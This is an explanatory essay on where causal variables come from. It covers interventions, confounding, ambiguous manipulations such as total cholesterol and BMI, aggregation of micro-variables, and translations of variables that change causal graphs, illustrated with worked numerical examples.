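# Where causal variables come from: causal feature learning and maps between causal models

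## Why do causal graphs need variables chosen in advance?

A causal model describes mathematically how some features of a system depend on others, and what would happen if something outside the system changed one of them. The geneticist Sewall Wright built early causal models in the 1920s, combining equations with diagrams of arrows. Most current work builds on later theories by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and by the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Researchers in epidemiology, economics and biology use causal models to predict the effects of treatments and policies, often from observational data.

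Every causal model starts from a list of variables. In a drug trial, the obvious variables are whether each patient took the drug and whether they recovered. Choosing variables is much harder for a brain scan that covers thousands of tiny regions, or for the pixels of a photograph, because someone has to decide which combinations of measurements to treat as a single cause. Two fields of research deal with that decision. Causal feature learning builds variables out of detailed measurements, and causal abstraction studies when a model with few variables faithfully summarizes a model with many.

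### Variables, graphs and equations

Suppose a town has a barometer. On any day the air pressure is low or high, the barometer reads low or high, and a storm occurs or doesn't, so the day has eight possible states. The variable "barometer reading" sorts these states into two groups, four with a low reading and four with a high one. Mathematicians call such a division into non-overlapping groups a partition, and every variable defines one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) expresses the same idea by describing a variable as a function that assigns a value to each possible world. The labels on the groups are a matter of convenience. Height in inches and height in feet sort people in the same way, and Spirtes remarks in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that the choice between them makes no difference to causal inference.

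A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If A is the air pressure, B the barometer reading and S the storm, the graph is B ← A → S, with no arrow between B and S. A cause is direct only relative to the variables in the graph. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, the knob controls the gas level, which controls the flame. If a modeller leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame, although the grill has not changed.

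A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the notation of Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, the town's model is:

- A = f_A(U_A)
- B = f_B(A, U_B)
- S = f_S(A, U_S)

Each U stands for outside influences, such as a sticky spring in the barometer or the humidity that helps a storm to form. Pearl describes these as factors that the modeller "decides to keep unexplained", so the modeller is already choosing what to leave out when writing the first equation. The equations run only from cause to effect, so air pressure determines the barometer's reading but not the reverse.

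Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer agrees with the pressure 90% of the time, and a storm comes on 70% of low-pressure days and 30% of high-pressure days.

### Seeing a value and setting it

The probability of a storm is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% given a low reading, and 34% given a high one. These are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to have the value x.

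Suppose a child opens the case and pushes the needle to "low". The chance of a storm is 50%, as on any other day. This is the probability of Y under an intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)). Pearl defines it by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the town, B = f_B(A, U_B) becomes B = low. The arrow from A to B disappears, so the reading no longer carries information about the pressure, but the storm still depends on the pressure.

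The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention in another way, by the conditions that a real process would have to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer have any influence on it;
2. I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X;
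3. no cause of I affects Y by a route that avoids X;
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo fails the second condition, because the act of giving a pill can help patients whatever the pill contains. A child who looks up the air pressure and sets the needle to match it fails the third. The conditions don't require a human agent, so a lightning strike could qualify. The definition uses causal terms, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. But it doesn't presuppose the causal claim being tested, because an experimenter can check whether I is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. Both Pearl and Woodward, however, assume that X is already there to be set.

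The difference between observing a variable and setting it matters most where experiments are difficult. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, gives the example of red wine and heart attacks. Moderate wine drinkers may have fewer heart attacks because their social and economic position leads to both moderate drinking and healthier habits. An insurer setting premiums needs only P(heart attack | wine), which is useful even if wine protects nobody, but an epidemiologist deciding whether to recommend wine needs P(heart attack | do(wine)). When a common cause of two variables makes these two quantities differ, statisticians call the problem confounding and the common cause a confounder.

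It is tempting to define a confounder as anything that correlates with both X and Y. Pearl shows why this fails: a variable halfway along the path from X to Y also correlates with both, and it confounds nothing. Telling the two cases apart takes causal assumptions, which no quantity of passive observation can supply. Once those assumptions are in place and the data include the confounder Z, a simple correction is available:

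P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula takes the probability of y for each value of the confounder and averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value is. For the barometer, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%, which is the right answer. It works because the variables include air pressure in enough detail.

### From data to a graph

If the graph is unknown, a discovery algorithm can sometimes recover part of it from the pattern of correlations. Two assumptions link graphs to probabilities.

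The causal Markov condition holds that once the direct causes of a variable are known, only its effects can carry any further information about it. Given the air pressure, the barometer adds nothing to a storm forecast. Formally, the joint probability splits into one factor for each variable, where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of Vᵢ:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Faithfulness is the converse. Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none from a numerical coincidence:

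X ⊥ Y | Z in the data ⇒ Z d-separates X from Y in the graph

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and d-separation is a graphical test for whether Z blocks every path along which information could pass between X and Y. Faithfulness fails if, for instance, a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly the same amount by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in linear models, the parameter values that produce such exact cancellations form a set of measure zero. Cancellations are still possible, and the entry treats faithfulness as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies an independence over one that merely permits it.

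The PC algorithm, the standard example, looks for pairs of variables that are independent given some set of the others. It draws a line between every remaining pair and adds arrowheads where the independences force a direction, which they often do not. If X and Z are dependent, but independent given Y, then X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z fit equally well, and the algorithm returns all three. If instead X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, only X → Y ← Z fits, provided there are no hidden common causes.

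Causal discovery starts from a set of variables that someone has already supplied. In Spirtes's formal statement of the problem, the input is a sample of measured variables, with any experimental results and background assumptions, and the desired output is a small set of causal models containing at least those variables. In the same article, he lists "find variable definitions" as an open problem. His example is brain imaging, where the thousands of quantities that a scanner records do not correspond to working units of the brain. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, he adds that discovery algorithms do not generally address how to choose variables, and asks whether personality traits such as extraversion might be mixtures of several other variables, as total cholesterol turned out to be.

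Whether the Markov condition holds depends on which variables are chosen. In Pearl's framework, the condition is a theorem that assumes the model includes enough variables for the outside influences to be independent of one another. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, treats it as an empirical claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as holding for well-chosen sets of large-scale variables. The condition can fail when variables overlap. If marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry are independent, the total for mathematics and physics will still correlate with the total for physics and chemistry, although neither total causes the other and no third thing causes both. The condition can also fail when a variable is too coarse.

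### Detailed variables and summary variables

To show what "too coarse" means, we can add the air pressure to the east of the town to the storm model as a variable E. Until now, this pressure has been among the outside influences U_S. E is low on half of all days and is independent of A, the pressure over the town. Together, A and E have four equally common states.

| Over the town (A) | To the east (E) | Areas with low pressure (N) | Low pressure anywhere (L) | Chance of a storm |
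|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 2 | yes | 90% |
| low | high | 1 | yes | 50% |
| high | low | 1 | yes | 50% |
| high | high | 0 | no | 10% |

The earlier figures still hold, since 70% is the average of 90% and 50%, and 30% is the average of 50% and 10%. A and E are micro-variables here, the variables of the more detailed description. N and L are macro-variables, whose values are functions of the micro-variables. Each macro-variable partitions the four states. N merges the two middle rows into one cell and keeps the other two separate, while L merges the first three rows. Merging cells of a partition produces a coarsening of it, so L is a coarsening of N, and both are coarsenings of the full four-state description.

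With plenty of data on N, B and S, the PC algorithm finds that the barometer and the storm are independent given N, so it draws no line between them. With L in place of N, it does draw a line, because on days with low pressure somewhere, a storm follows 69% of low readings and 54% of high ones. The percentages differ because a low reading makes the first two rows of the table more likely and the third less likely. Since PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes, the line means that either the barometer or the storm causes the other. Correcting for confounding with L as the confounder also gives the wrong answer. It puts the chance of a storm at 54% after setting the needle to "low" and 43% after setting it to "high", when the true figure is 50% for both.

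Some algorithms, such as FCI, are more cautious. Spirtes describes FCI as reliable with unlimited data, even when common causes are unmeasured. It would leave open the possibility that something unmeasured links the barometer to the storm, which is correct but not very informative. FCI would not split L into its parts, because it looks for a graph over the variables it is given, while allowing for unmeasured ones.

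Grouping variables is different from merging states. *From Local to Cluster* (2026), a framework for causal discovery, defines a graph over clusters of micro-variables, with an arrow between two clusters wherever an arrow joins a member of one to a member of the other. Intervening on a cluster means setting all its members at once. A cluster made of A and E would keep all four states distinct, so it would simplify the graph without discarding any detail. N and L discard detail, and whether that does harm depends on which states they merge.

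Even four states can be partitioned in fifteen ways. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ states, which can be partitioned in far too many ways to search by trial and error. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) addressed problems of this sort, in which the data do not include the causal variables and a method has to construct them from micro-variables.

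We need to know which groupings of the details make usable causes, as N does for the storm and L does not, and what determines which details we start with. The table has four rows because it divides the air into two areas and the pressure into two levels. A meteorologist with more instruments would have started from a different table, with other groupings to choose from.

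## What if a variable lumps together different causes?

If someone could control the air around the town, they could set L, the variable for low pressure anywhere, to "yes" in different ways. Lowering the pressure both over the town and to the east would make the chance of a storm 90%, while lowering it in only one of those places would make the chance 50%. Either would set L to "yes", so an instruction to do that doesn't specify which to choose. N, the number of areas with low pressure, is safer because both ways of setting N to 1 give a 50% chance.

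Spirtes and Scheines (2004) named this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. A manipulation is ambiguous when it sets a macro-variable to a value that several micro-states can realise, and those micro-states have different effects. The effect of setting a variable like L therefore depends on how it is set, although theories of causal inference generally assume that it doesn't.

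### Total cholesterol

The main example in the article is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that LDL causes heart disease and that HDL prevents it. (Later research has cast doubt on whether HDL protects the heart, but the argument works for any two components with different effects.) Researchers who measured only the total might conclude that cholesterol causes heart disease, and recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. Different diets would change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials would give conflicting results.

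The table below uses the article's invented figures, in which 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Across the whole population, the risk is 48%. If doctors brought everyone's total to medium, the risk could fall to 10% or rise to 80%, depending on which component they made high. Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to describe the effect of a medium total: give the whole range, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the total, say "can't tell", or report a single figure. They regard a single figure as misleading, but a randomized trial would produce one. If everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug,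 the trial measures the effect of the mixture of LDL and HDL that the drug produces. The results would not show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect.

*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that the estimated effect of a combined treatment can be negative even when every component has a positive effect. Suppose an hour of tutoring adds five marks to a pupil's exam result and an hour of video lessons adds one. If the pupils with two hours of help had only tutoring, they gain ten marks. If those with three hours had only video lessons, they gain three, so the third hour of help appears to lower the result by seven marks.

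### What data on the total can reveal

Now suppose researchers cannot measure HDL and LDL separately. They have data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases. Unknown to them, high HDL raises the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of Disease 2 from 30% to 80%.

In these data, the two diseases are independent, but both correlate with total cholesterol. A standard discovery algorithm therefore infers that total cholesterol causes neither disease. In one sense that is right, since HDL is a common cause of the total and Disease 1. But nobody can change the total without changing HDL or LDL. Moving it from low to high means moving HDL from low to high, which raises the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%. A policymaker who relied on the algorithm's result would wrongly expect the risk to stay the same.

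Spirtes and Scheines therefore work out what the data support if any manipulation might be ambiguous. With four variables, there are twelve questions about how changing one variable affects another. An algorithm that assumes manipulations are unambiguous can answer six of them. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity can answer two, finding that neither Disease 1 nor Disease 2 affects the other. It returns "can't tell" for the other ten.

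They then change the risks of heart disease to 10% when both components are low, 30% when exactly one is high and 80% when both are high. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give a risk of 30%, so they call the effect of the total on heart disease determinate. With the original risks, heart disease affects 36% of medium-cholesterol patients who have Disease 1 and 77% of those who don't, because patients with Disease 1 are more likely to have high HDL. With the new risks, Disease 1 doesn't help predict heart disease once the total is known. This extra independence in the data lets the algorithm infer that setting the total gives a risk of P(heart disease | total), even without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous. It can now answer six of the twelve questions.

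The inference relies on an independence that violates faithfulness. HDL and LDL both have arrows to heart disease, and nothing in the graph makes their effects match. The independence holds only because two of the risks happen to be equal, and faithfulness excludes such numerical coincidences. On a strict reading, faithfulness implies that total cholesterol never has a determinate effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines weaken the principle to allow this exception.

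A dataset that includes both a total and the parts that define it creates a second problem for faithfulness. Total cholesterol and LDL together determine HDL, so HDL adds no information about Disease 1 once the other two are known. The PC algorithm would therefore delete the line between HDL and Disease 1, even though HDL causes the disease.

A variable that is safe for one purpose can also be ambiguous for another. Even with the new risks, setting the total to medium has no determinate effect on Disease 1, because Disease 1 still depends on HDL. The method also has limits. If the two diseases are correlated but become independent given some third measured variable, no simple reinterpretation of the algorithm's output is both reliable and informative. In every such case that Spirtes and Scheines examined, they could at least tell from the data that something was wrong, but they had no proof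 that this is always possible.

### The dispute over obesity

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem with body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected to observational studies of how obesity affects mortality because such studies do not specify how people's BMI would change. Different methods could bring the same person to the same BMI with a different risk of death. For example, they expect exercise to produce lower mortality than dieting, as the philosopher Zili Dong describes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Hernán and Taubman recommend that research meant to guide policy focus on such behaviours instead of obesity.

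Their technical complaint is that these studies violate consistency, the assumption that a person who happens to have X = x has the outcome they would have had if an intervention had set X to x. If several interventions can set X to x and they produce different outcomes, the assumption has no clear meaning.

One response is to make the different methods part of the question. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, treat each detailed state behind a coarse variable as a version of the treatment. Among the effects they study are those that result from setting the versions to a distribution chosen in advance. If q(v | x) is the share of people with X = x who receive version v, then:

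P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ_v P(y | do(v)) q(v | x)

Suppose 30% of patients reach a medium total through high HDL and 70% through high LDL. The risk of heart disease is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%. If the shares are reversed, it is 31%. The risk has a definite value only once someone has chosen q.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a reply with the same main title as Hernán and Taubman's article, denies that the effect of obesity depends on any such choice. On his account, do(obesity = x) refers to the smallest change that would make obesity equal x while leaving everything else alone, even if no one could make that change. Diet and exercise are tools for changing obesity, and he attributes their side effects to the tools rather than to obesity. In his view, consistency then follows from the definitions, so no study can violate it.

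Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride. Doctors likewise discuss the effects of blood pressure without listing the ways to lower it. Pearl also argues that knowing such effects is useful for policy. If research showed that smoking had no effect on cancer, we would know that neither higher cigarette taxes nor anti-smoking lessons in schools could prevent cancer by reducing smoking.

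But Pearl agrees that BMI is only a rough proxy, and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. His defence applies to interventions that set every factor on that list. Setting BMI to 30 doesn't do this, since two people with the same BMI can differ in how much fat and muscle they carry. Pearl observes that the instruction "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of effects unless we add assumptions. If the different bodies that share a BMI of 30 have different risks, "set BMI to 30" has a range of effects in the same way.

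Dong separates the problem with exercise from the problem with total cholesterol. Exercise, as an intervention on obesity, may also affect mortality by strengthening the heart. That would violate Woodward's second condition on interventions, and philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. Researchers can sometimes correct for this by subtracting the direct effect of exercise or by adjusting for a variable on the path that bypasses obesity. Total cholesterol is harder, because even an ideal intervention on it would have no single effect. Adjusting for HDL doesn't help, since changing the total while holding HDL fixed just means changing LDL.

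Whether obesity is more like the first case or the second depends on whether excess fat harms different people in much the same way. Dong points out that this is a physiological question, which Hernán and Taubman don't address in their argument. They give evidence that methods of losing weight differ in their results, but obesity could still have a single, well-defined effect.

Researchers can replace a variable that mixes different causes. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, 2015) constructs replacements by merging only detailed states that have the same effects. Researchers can also keep the variable and tolerate some ambiguity, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and support more general claims. Dong's example is biodiversity, which tends to go with stable ecosystems. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact,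 and therefore in how stable they are. Biodiversity may still be usable as a cause if we compare only habitats with similar interactions.

Race presents another difficulty, which Dong thinks Pearl underestimates. People disagree about whether changing someone's race would mean changing their genes, their upbringing or their ancestry, and each change would have different effects. Measuring all three more precisely would not settle which one "race" refers to.

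### Changing a whole without changing its parts

If we hold HDL fixed, total cholesterol can change only if LDL changes, and if we hold both fixed, the total can't change at all. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner (2010) concludes from this kind of impossibility that, on Woodward's original theory, a macro-variable never causes the things that its parts cause.

Baumgartner's topic is the mind. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on brain states, which means that a person's mental state cannot change unless something in the brain changes too. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had argued that Woodward's theory allows mental states to cause behaviour even if they are not identical to brain states. Baumgartner replies with an argument that also applies to cholesterol:

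1. If total cholesterol causes heart disease, there must be a possible intervention on the total that is independent of every cause of heart disease lying off the path from the total to the disease.
2. HDL and LDL affect heart disease, and they don't do so by way of the total, because the total is their sum and not one of their effects.
3. The intervention must therefore be independent of HDL and LDL.
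4. The total cannot change unless HDL or LDL changes.
5. So no such intervention is possible, and total cholesterol doesn't cause heart disease.

Leaving HDL and LDL out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's definition requires an intervention to be independent of other causes, including those the model omits.

Baumgartner doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks science has to discover whether mental states cause behaviour, and that a theory that rules out mental causation by definition may be too strict. The other option is to reject the assumption that macro-properties are distinct from the micro-properties beneath them. He considers a weaker version of Woodward's theory that applies only where suitable interventions are possible. That version blocks the argument but doesn't determine whether the macro-variable is a cause.

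Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this type hold the wrong things fixed. Experimenters should control for confounders, but a variable's own parts are not confounders. In the revised definition that Dong describes, a path from the intervention to the outcome through the parts no longer counts as avoiding the variable. This seems right, because an experiment that changed the total and left both parts unchanged is impossible by definition, and we can't learn anything about what causes heart disease from the lack of one.

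Woodward replies that we may change the parts along with the whole, which is enough for N. We can set N to 1 by lowering the pressure in either place, and the chance of a storm is the same whichever we choose. For total cholesterol, we would still need to know which parts to change.

### How totals create and hide confounding

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) builds that choice into the definition of an intervention. In its framework, setting a macro-variable to a value always comes with a micro-realization, a probability distribution over the detailed states that have this value. It plays the same role as q in the formula above. The paper's main result is that the micro-realization can determine whether a causal relation appears to be confounded, in addition to affecting the size of an effect.

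Their example is a pair of identical shops, A and B, that each sell two products at prices α₁ and α₂. Sales of the products, X₁ and X₂, vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The owners want to know how total sales, T = X₁ + X₂, affect revenue, R = α₁X₁ + α₂X₂. Nothing confounds the relation between the individual products' sales and revenue, since sales and prices determine revenue exactly.

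The owner of shop A sets T to some value t, and splits it between the products at random, using the distribution of splits found in past data with the same total. The experiment therefore reproduces the past relation between T and R, in which each extra item brings in:

Cov(R, T) / Var(T) = (α₁σ₁² + α₂σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The owner of shop B lets the first product sell as usual, and adjusts the advertising for the second until total sales reach t. This makes X₂ equal to t − X₁, so revenue is:

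R = α₁X₁ + α₂(t − X₁) = α₂t + (α₁ − α₂)X₁

Suppose the prices are £10 and £2 and the variances are equal. Shop A earns £6 for each extra item, as in the past data, but shop B earns only £2. The owner of shop B would conclude that the past relation was confounded. In those data, the leftover term (α₁ − α₂)X₁ behaves like a hidden common cause. It affects revenue, and it correlates with total sales because X₁ is part of the total. But a search for an outside factor that drives both sales and revenue would find nothing.

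Zhu and colleagues count any difference between P(R | T = t) and P(R | do(T = t)) as confounding at the level of the totals. Dong attributes such misleading associations to a poor choice of variable and doesn't call them confounding. The discrepancy disappears if the two prices are equal, because every way of splitting the total then earns the same revenue. The totals then also meet the condition for an exact transformation, which *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines as one where the detailed and summary models agree after every allowed intervention.

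The reverse can happen too. Suppose a promotion offers items at a reduced price of £1, and customers buy one full-price item of the same product with each reduced one. The promotion confounds the relation between full-price sales and revenue. With full prices of £10 and £2 and the same pattern of sales as before, each extra full-price item goes with £7 of extra revenue, of which £1 comes from the reduced item bought with it. If the shop increased full-price sales directly, using the usual mix of products, it would earn only £6 per extra item.

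But the shop can also change the mix. If five of every eight extra full-price items are the more expensive product, revenue rises by 5/8 × £10 + 3/8 × £2 = £7 per item, exactly as in the past data. With the right amount of randomness in the mix, the spread of revenues matches too. The totals then look unconfounded, although the promotion still confounds sales and revenue for each product. Zhu and colleagues show that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, the confounding can be hidden this way if the prices differ and revenue varies enough among days with the same total. If all full prices are equal, changing the mix has no effect on revenue and the confounding stays visible. They also prove that, in models with a finite number of states, some probabilities make the confounding cancel out if the aggregation is coarse enough, but the proof doesn't show how common such probabilities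 are.

Given all this freedom, Zhu and colleagues propose a default, which is to do what shop A did. A natural macro-intervention sets the macro-variable to a value and draws the detailed state from the distribution that normally accompanies that value. If x stands for the detailed states and x̄ for the value of the macro-variable, then, as long as nothing confounds the detailed relation:

P(ȳ | do(x̄)) = Σ_x P(ȳ | do(x)) P(x | x̄) = Σ_x P(ȳ | x) P(x | x̄) = P(ȳ | x̄)

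The second step uses the absence of confounding, and the last uses the fact that x determines x̄. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect directly from observational data on the macro-variables, without knowing the detailed equations. Carrying out the intervention is harder. A retailer with thousands of products would have to draw a random sales figure for each one and then make actual sales match it, which could be costly, according to the article.

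The default also depends on the population. Of the people with medium cholesterol in the earlier table, 27% have high HDL and 73% have high LDL, so a natural intervention that sets total cholesterol to medium gives a 61% risk of heart disease. In a population where half of people have high HDL and a fifth have high LDL, the shares among people with medium cholesterol would be 80% and 20%, and the same intervention would give a 24% risk, even though the effects of HDL and LDL on the heart are unchanged.

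Gas pressure doesn't have this problem, which helps explain why Pearl's comparison is so persuasive. Zhu and colleagues note that in equilibrium thermodynamics, the molecules have the same distribution of detailed states whether someone sets the pressure or only observes it. Physics determines this distribution (the natural micro-realization), but no comparable law determines the mix of LDL and HDL behind a given cholesterol total.

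Suppose we have a longer causal chain, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, and we replace all three with totals. The total for Y may lose details through which X influences Z. If the total for X still helps predict the total for Z once we know the total for Y, the summary graph needs an arrow from X to Z that the detailed graph doesn't have. We can check this using only data on the totals.

A natural macro-intervention is different from simply waiting for the right total to occur. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers the extreme case in which "setting" a total means only selecting the occasions when it has the desired value. Where there is confounding, this can suggest an effect that doesn't exist, as it would for the barometer and the storm. The natural macro-intervention avoids this mistake because it takes the mix from past data and imposes it on the components. But *Lost in Aggregation*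 observes that people often estimate causal effects because they want to do something outside the usual pattern. A new drug may produce a combination of LDL and HDL that was rare before, and the natural macro-intervention is little help in predicting what such a drug would do.

Even the direction of causation can depend on how an aggregate variable is changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes a system in which X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂. Let X̄ be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ will find that X̄ affects Ȳ, while someone who can change only Y₂ will find that Ȳ affects X̄. Both are right, because the direction of the arrow between the averages depends on which actions are available.

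## Can one system have two different causal graphs?

Totals cause trouble partly because they discard information. Total cholesterol, for example, doesn't determine LDL and HDL. But a change of variables can alter the causal graph even when it discards nothing. Suppose a clinic replaces each patient's height and weight with two new numbers, height plus weight and height minus weight. The original numbers can be calculated from the new ones, so no information is lost. Spirtes, who uses this example, calls such a replacement a translation and asks how it affects causal inference.

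The question resembles an older puzzle about ordinary words. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is either green and observed before a certain date, say 2100, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. Sober asks in *No Model, No Inference* why these observations should support "all emeralds are green" any more than "all emeralds are grue". The two generalizations lead to different predictions, because the second implies that an emerald first dug up in 2100 will be blue.

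"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but it needs the date only because we define it in terms of "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" with a date, as "grue if observed before 2100, and bleen otherwise".

### Two particles

Spirtes's main example is a large collection of pairs of particles, with positions P₁ and P₂ along a line. Each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. Across the collection, the two positions are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Spirtes translates them into:

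- C = 2P₁ + P₂
- D = P₁ + 2P₂

Like the positions, C and D stay the same until something intervenes, and neither affects the other. Yet they have a correlation of 0.8, because both are calculated from the same positions. Spirtes argues that the positions are not common causes of C and D, because causes in his models come before their effects, and C and D at a given moment are only another description of the positions at that moment. The causal Markov condition, in its usual form, therefore holds for the positions and fails for C and D. Spirtes repairs it by letting the double-headed arrow, which usually marks a hidden common cause, also mark a correlation created by translating one set of variables into another.

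Interventions on single variables don't correspond one-to-one either. If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one position changes both new variables. Likewise, changing only one of the new variables requires moving both particles. Lowering C to 4 while leaving D at 8, for example, requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

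Spirtes then applies the same translation to a system in which A causes B, with A = e_A and B = 3A + e_B. Once the system has settled, the new variables C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B satisfy:

- C = D − e_C
- D = (4/3)C + (1/3)e_D

Here e_C and e_D are the translated outside influences. C and D now depend on each other, so a graph with one arrow has become a cycle. The outside influences are also correlated. When Spirtes wrote, FCI could handle the correlations and another algorithm could handle cycles, but no known algorithm was provably reliable for both together. He concludes that the "wrong" variables make causal inference much harder. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, takes the example to suggest the stronger claim that no set of causal variables is the correct one.

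### An arrow that disappears

If bad variables always produced cycles and unexplained correlations, we could recognise them. But some translations give a graph that is as tidy as the original. Suppose that in a certain firm, employees' years of service (x₁) and pay in thousands of pounds (x₂) follow these equations, with independent outside influences e₁ and e₂:

- x₁ = e₁
- x₂ = a·x₁ + e₂

Each year of service adds £2,000 to an employee's pay, so a is 2, and the graph is x₁ → x₂. Now define two new variables:

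- y₁ = x₁ = e₁
- y₂ = x₂ − a·x₁ = e₂

The second is base pay, meaning pay without the supplement for service. Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, the arrow between them disappears. Both models satisfy the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, so a discovery algorithm could accept either set of variables.

The two graphs don't contradict each other. Length of service affects pay but not base pay, and someone using either description can accept both facts. The graphs differ in which actions are simple interventions.

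| Action | Using service and pay | Using service and base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone £40,000 | do(x₂ = 40) | set y₂ to 40 − 2y₁ |
| Give everyone a base pay of £30,000 | set x₂ to 30 + 2x₁ | do(y₂ = 30) |
| Credit everyone with ten years' service | do(x₁ = 10) | do(y₁ = 10) |

If the firm pays everyone £40,000, an employee with five years' service has a base pay of £30,000 and one with ten years' service has a base pay of £20,000. In terms of base pay, this is a policy that depends on length of service, not an ordinary intervention. The same is true of fixing base pay when it is described in terms of total pay, because total pay then varies with length of service. Only the last action is a simple intervention in both descriptions.

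### From any linear graph to any other

Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, including models with feedback. For models without cycles, a short derivation shows how much freedom there is. Let x be the list of variables and e the list of independent outside influences, and let B be a matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is the direct effect of xⱼ on xᵢ. If I is the identity matrix, then:

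x = Bx + e, so (I − B)x = e

Now choose any other acyclic graph with the same number of variables, and put its coefficients in a matrix B′. Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and define:

y = Tx, where T = (I − B′)⁻¹D(I − B)

Multiplying both sides by (I − B′) gives:

(I − B′)y = D(I − B)x = De, so y = B′y + De

The new variables fit the chosen graph. Their outside influences are the original ones, rescaled, so these influences are still independent. T has an inverse because neither graph has a cycle, so the translation loses no information. The pay example is the case where B′ is zero and D is the identity matrix.

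We can also reverse the arrow in that example by keeping base pay as y₂ and replacing years of service with a seniority score, y₁ = x₁/2 + x₂/4. The score gives half a point for each year of service and a quarter of a point for each £1,000 of pay. Then y₁ = y₂/4 + e₁, so base pay now affects the seniority score. Three variables have 25 possible acyclic graphs, and the formula can turn any of them into any other.

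The derivation works for any distributions of the outside influences. Even if we could recover these influences exactly from the data, we could still build every graph from them. Normal distributions allow even more choices. P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂ are then independent of each other, just as the two positions are. Spirtes notes that linear systems with normally distributed variables always have infinitely many translations that satisfy his version of the Markov condition.

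Eberhardt finds less freedom with variables that have only a few values. Two yes-or-no variables have four joint states, which can be rearranged in only 24 ways. Translating two independent yes-or-no variables into another such pair can therefore produce only a limited number of correlations, and any other correlation would need a causal explanation. His result is also limited to models in which the outside influences stay fixed while the system settles. He doesn't know whether it holds when they change at every step.

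### Can the available interventions decide?

Eberhardt examines two ways of choosing among sets of variables: the interventions that we can carry out, and a preference for simpler causal systems.

Interventions seem to favour the particles' positions over C and D. Spirtes points out that the two particles are in different places, so moving one is a local action. Changing C without changing D means moving both at once, by amounts that depend on where each one is. To do this reliably, a mechanism would have to send a signal between the particles faster than light.

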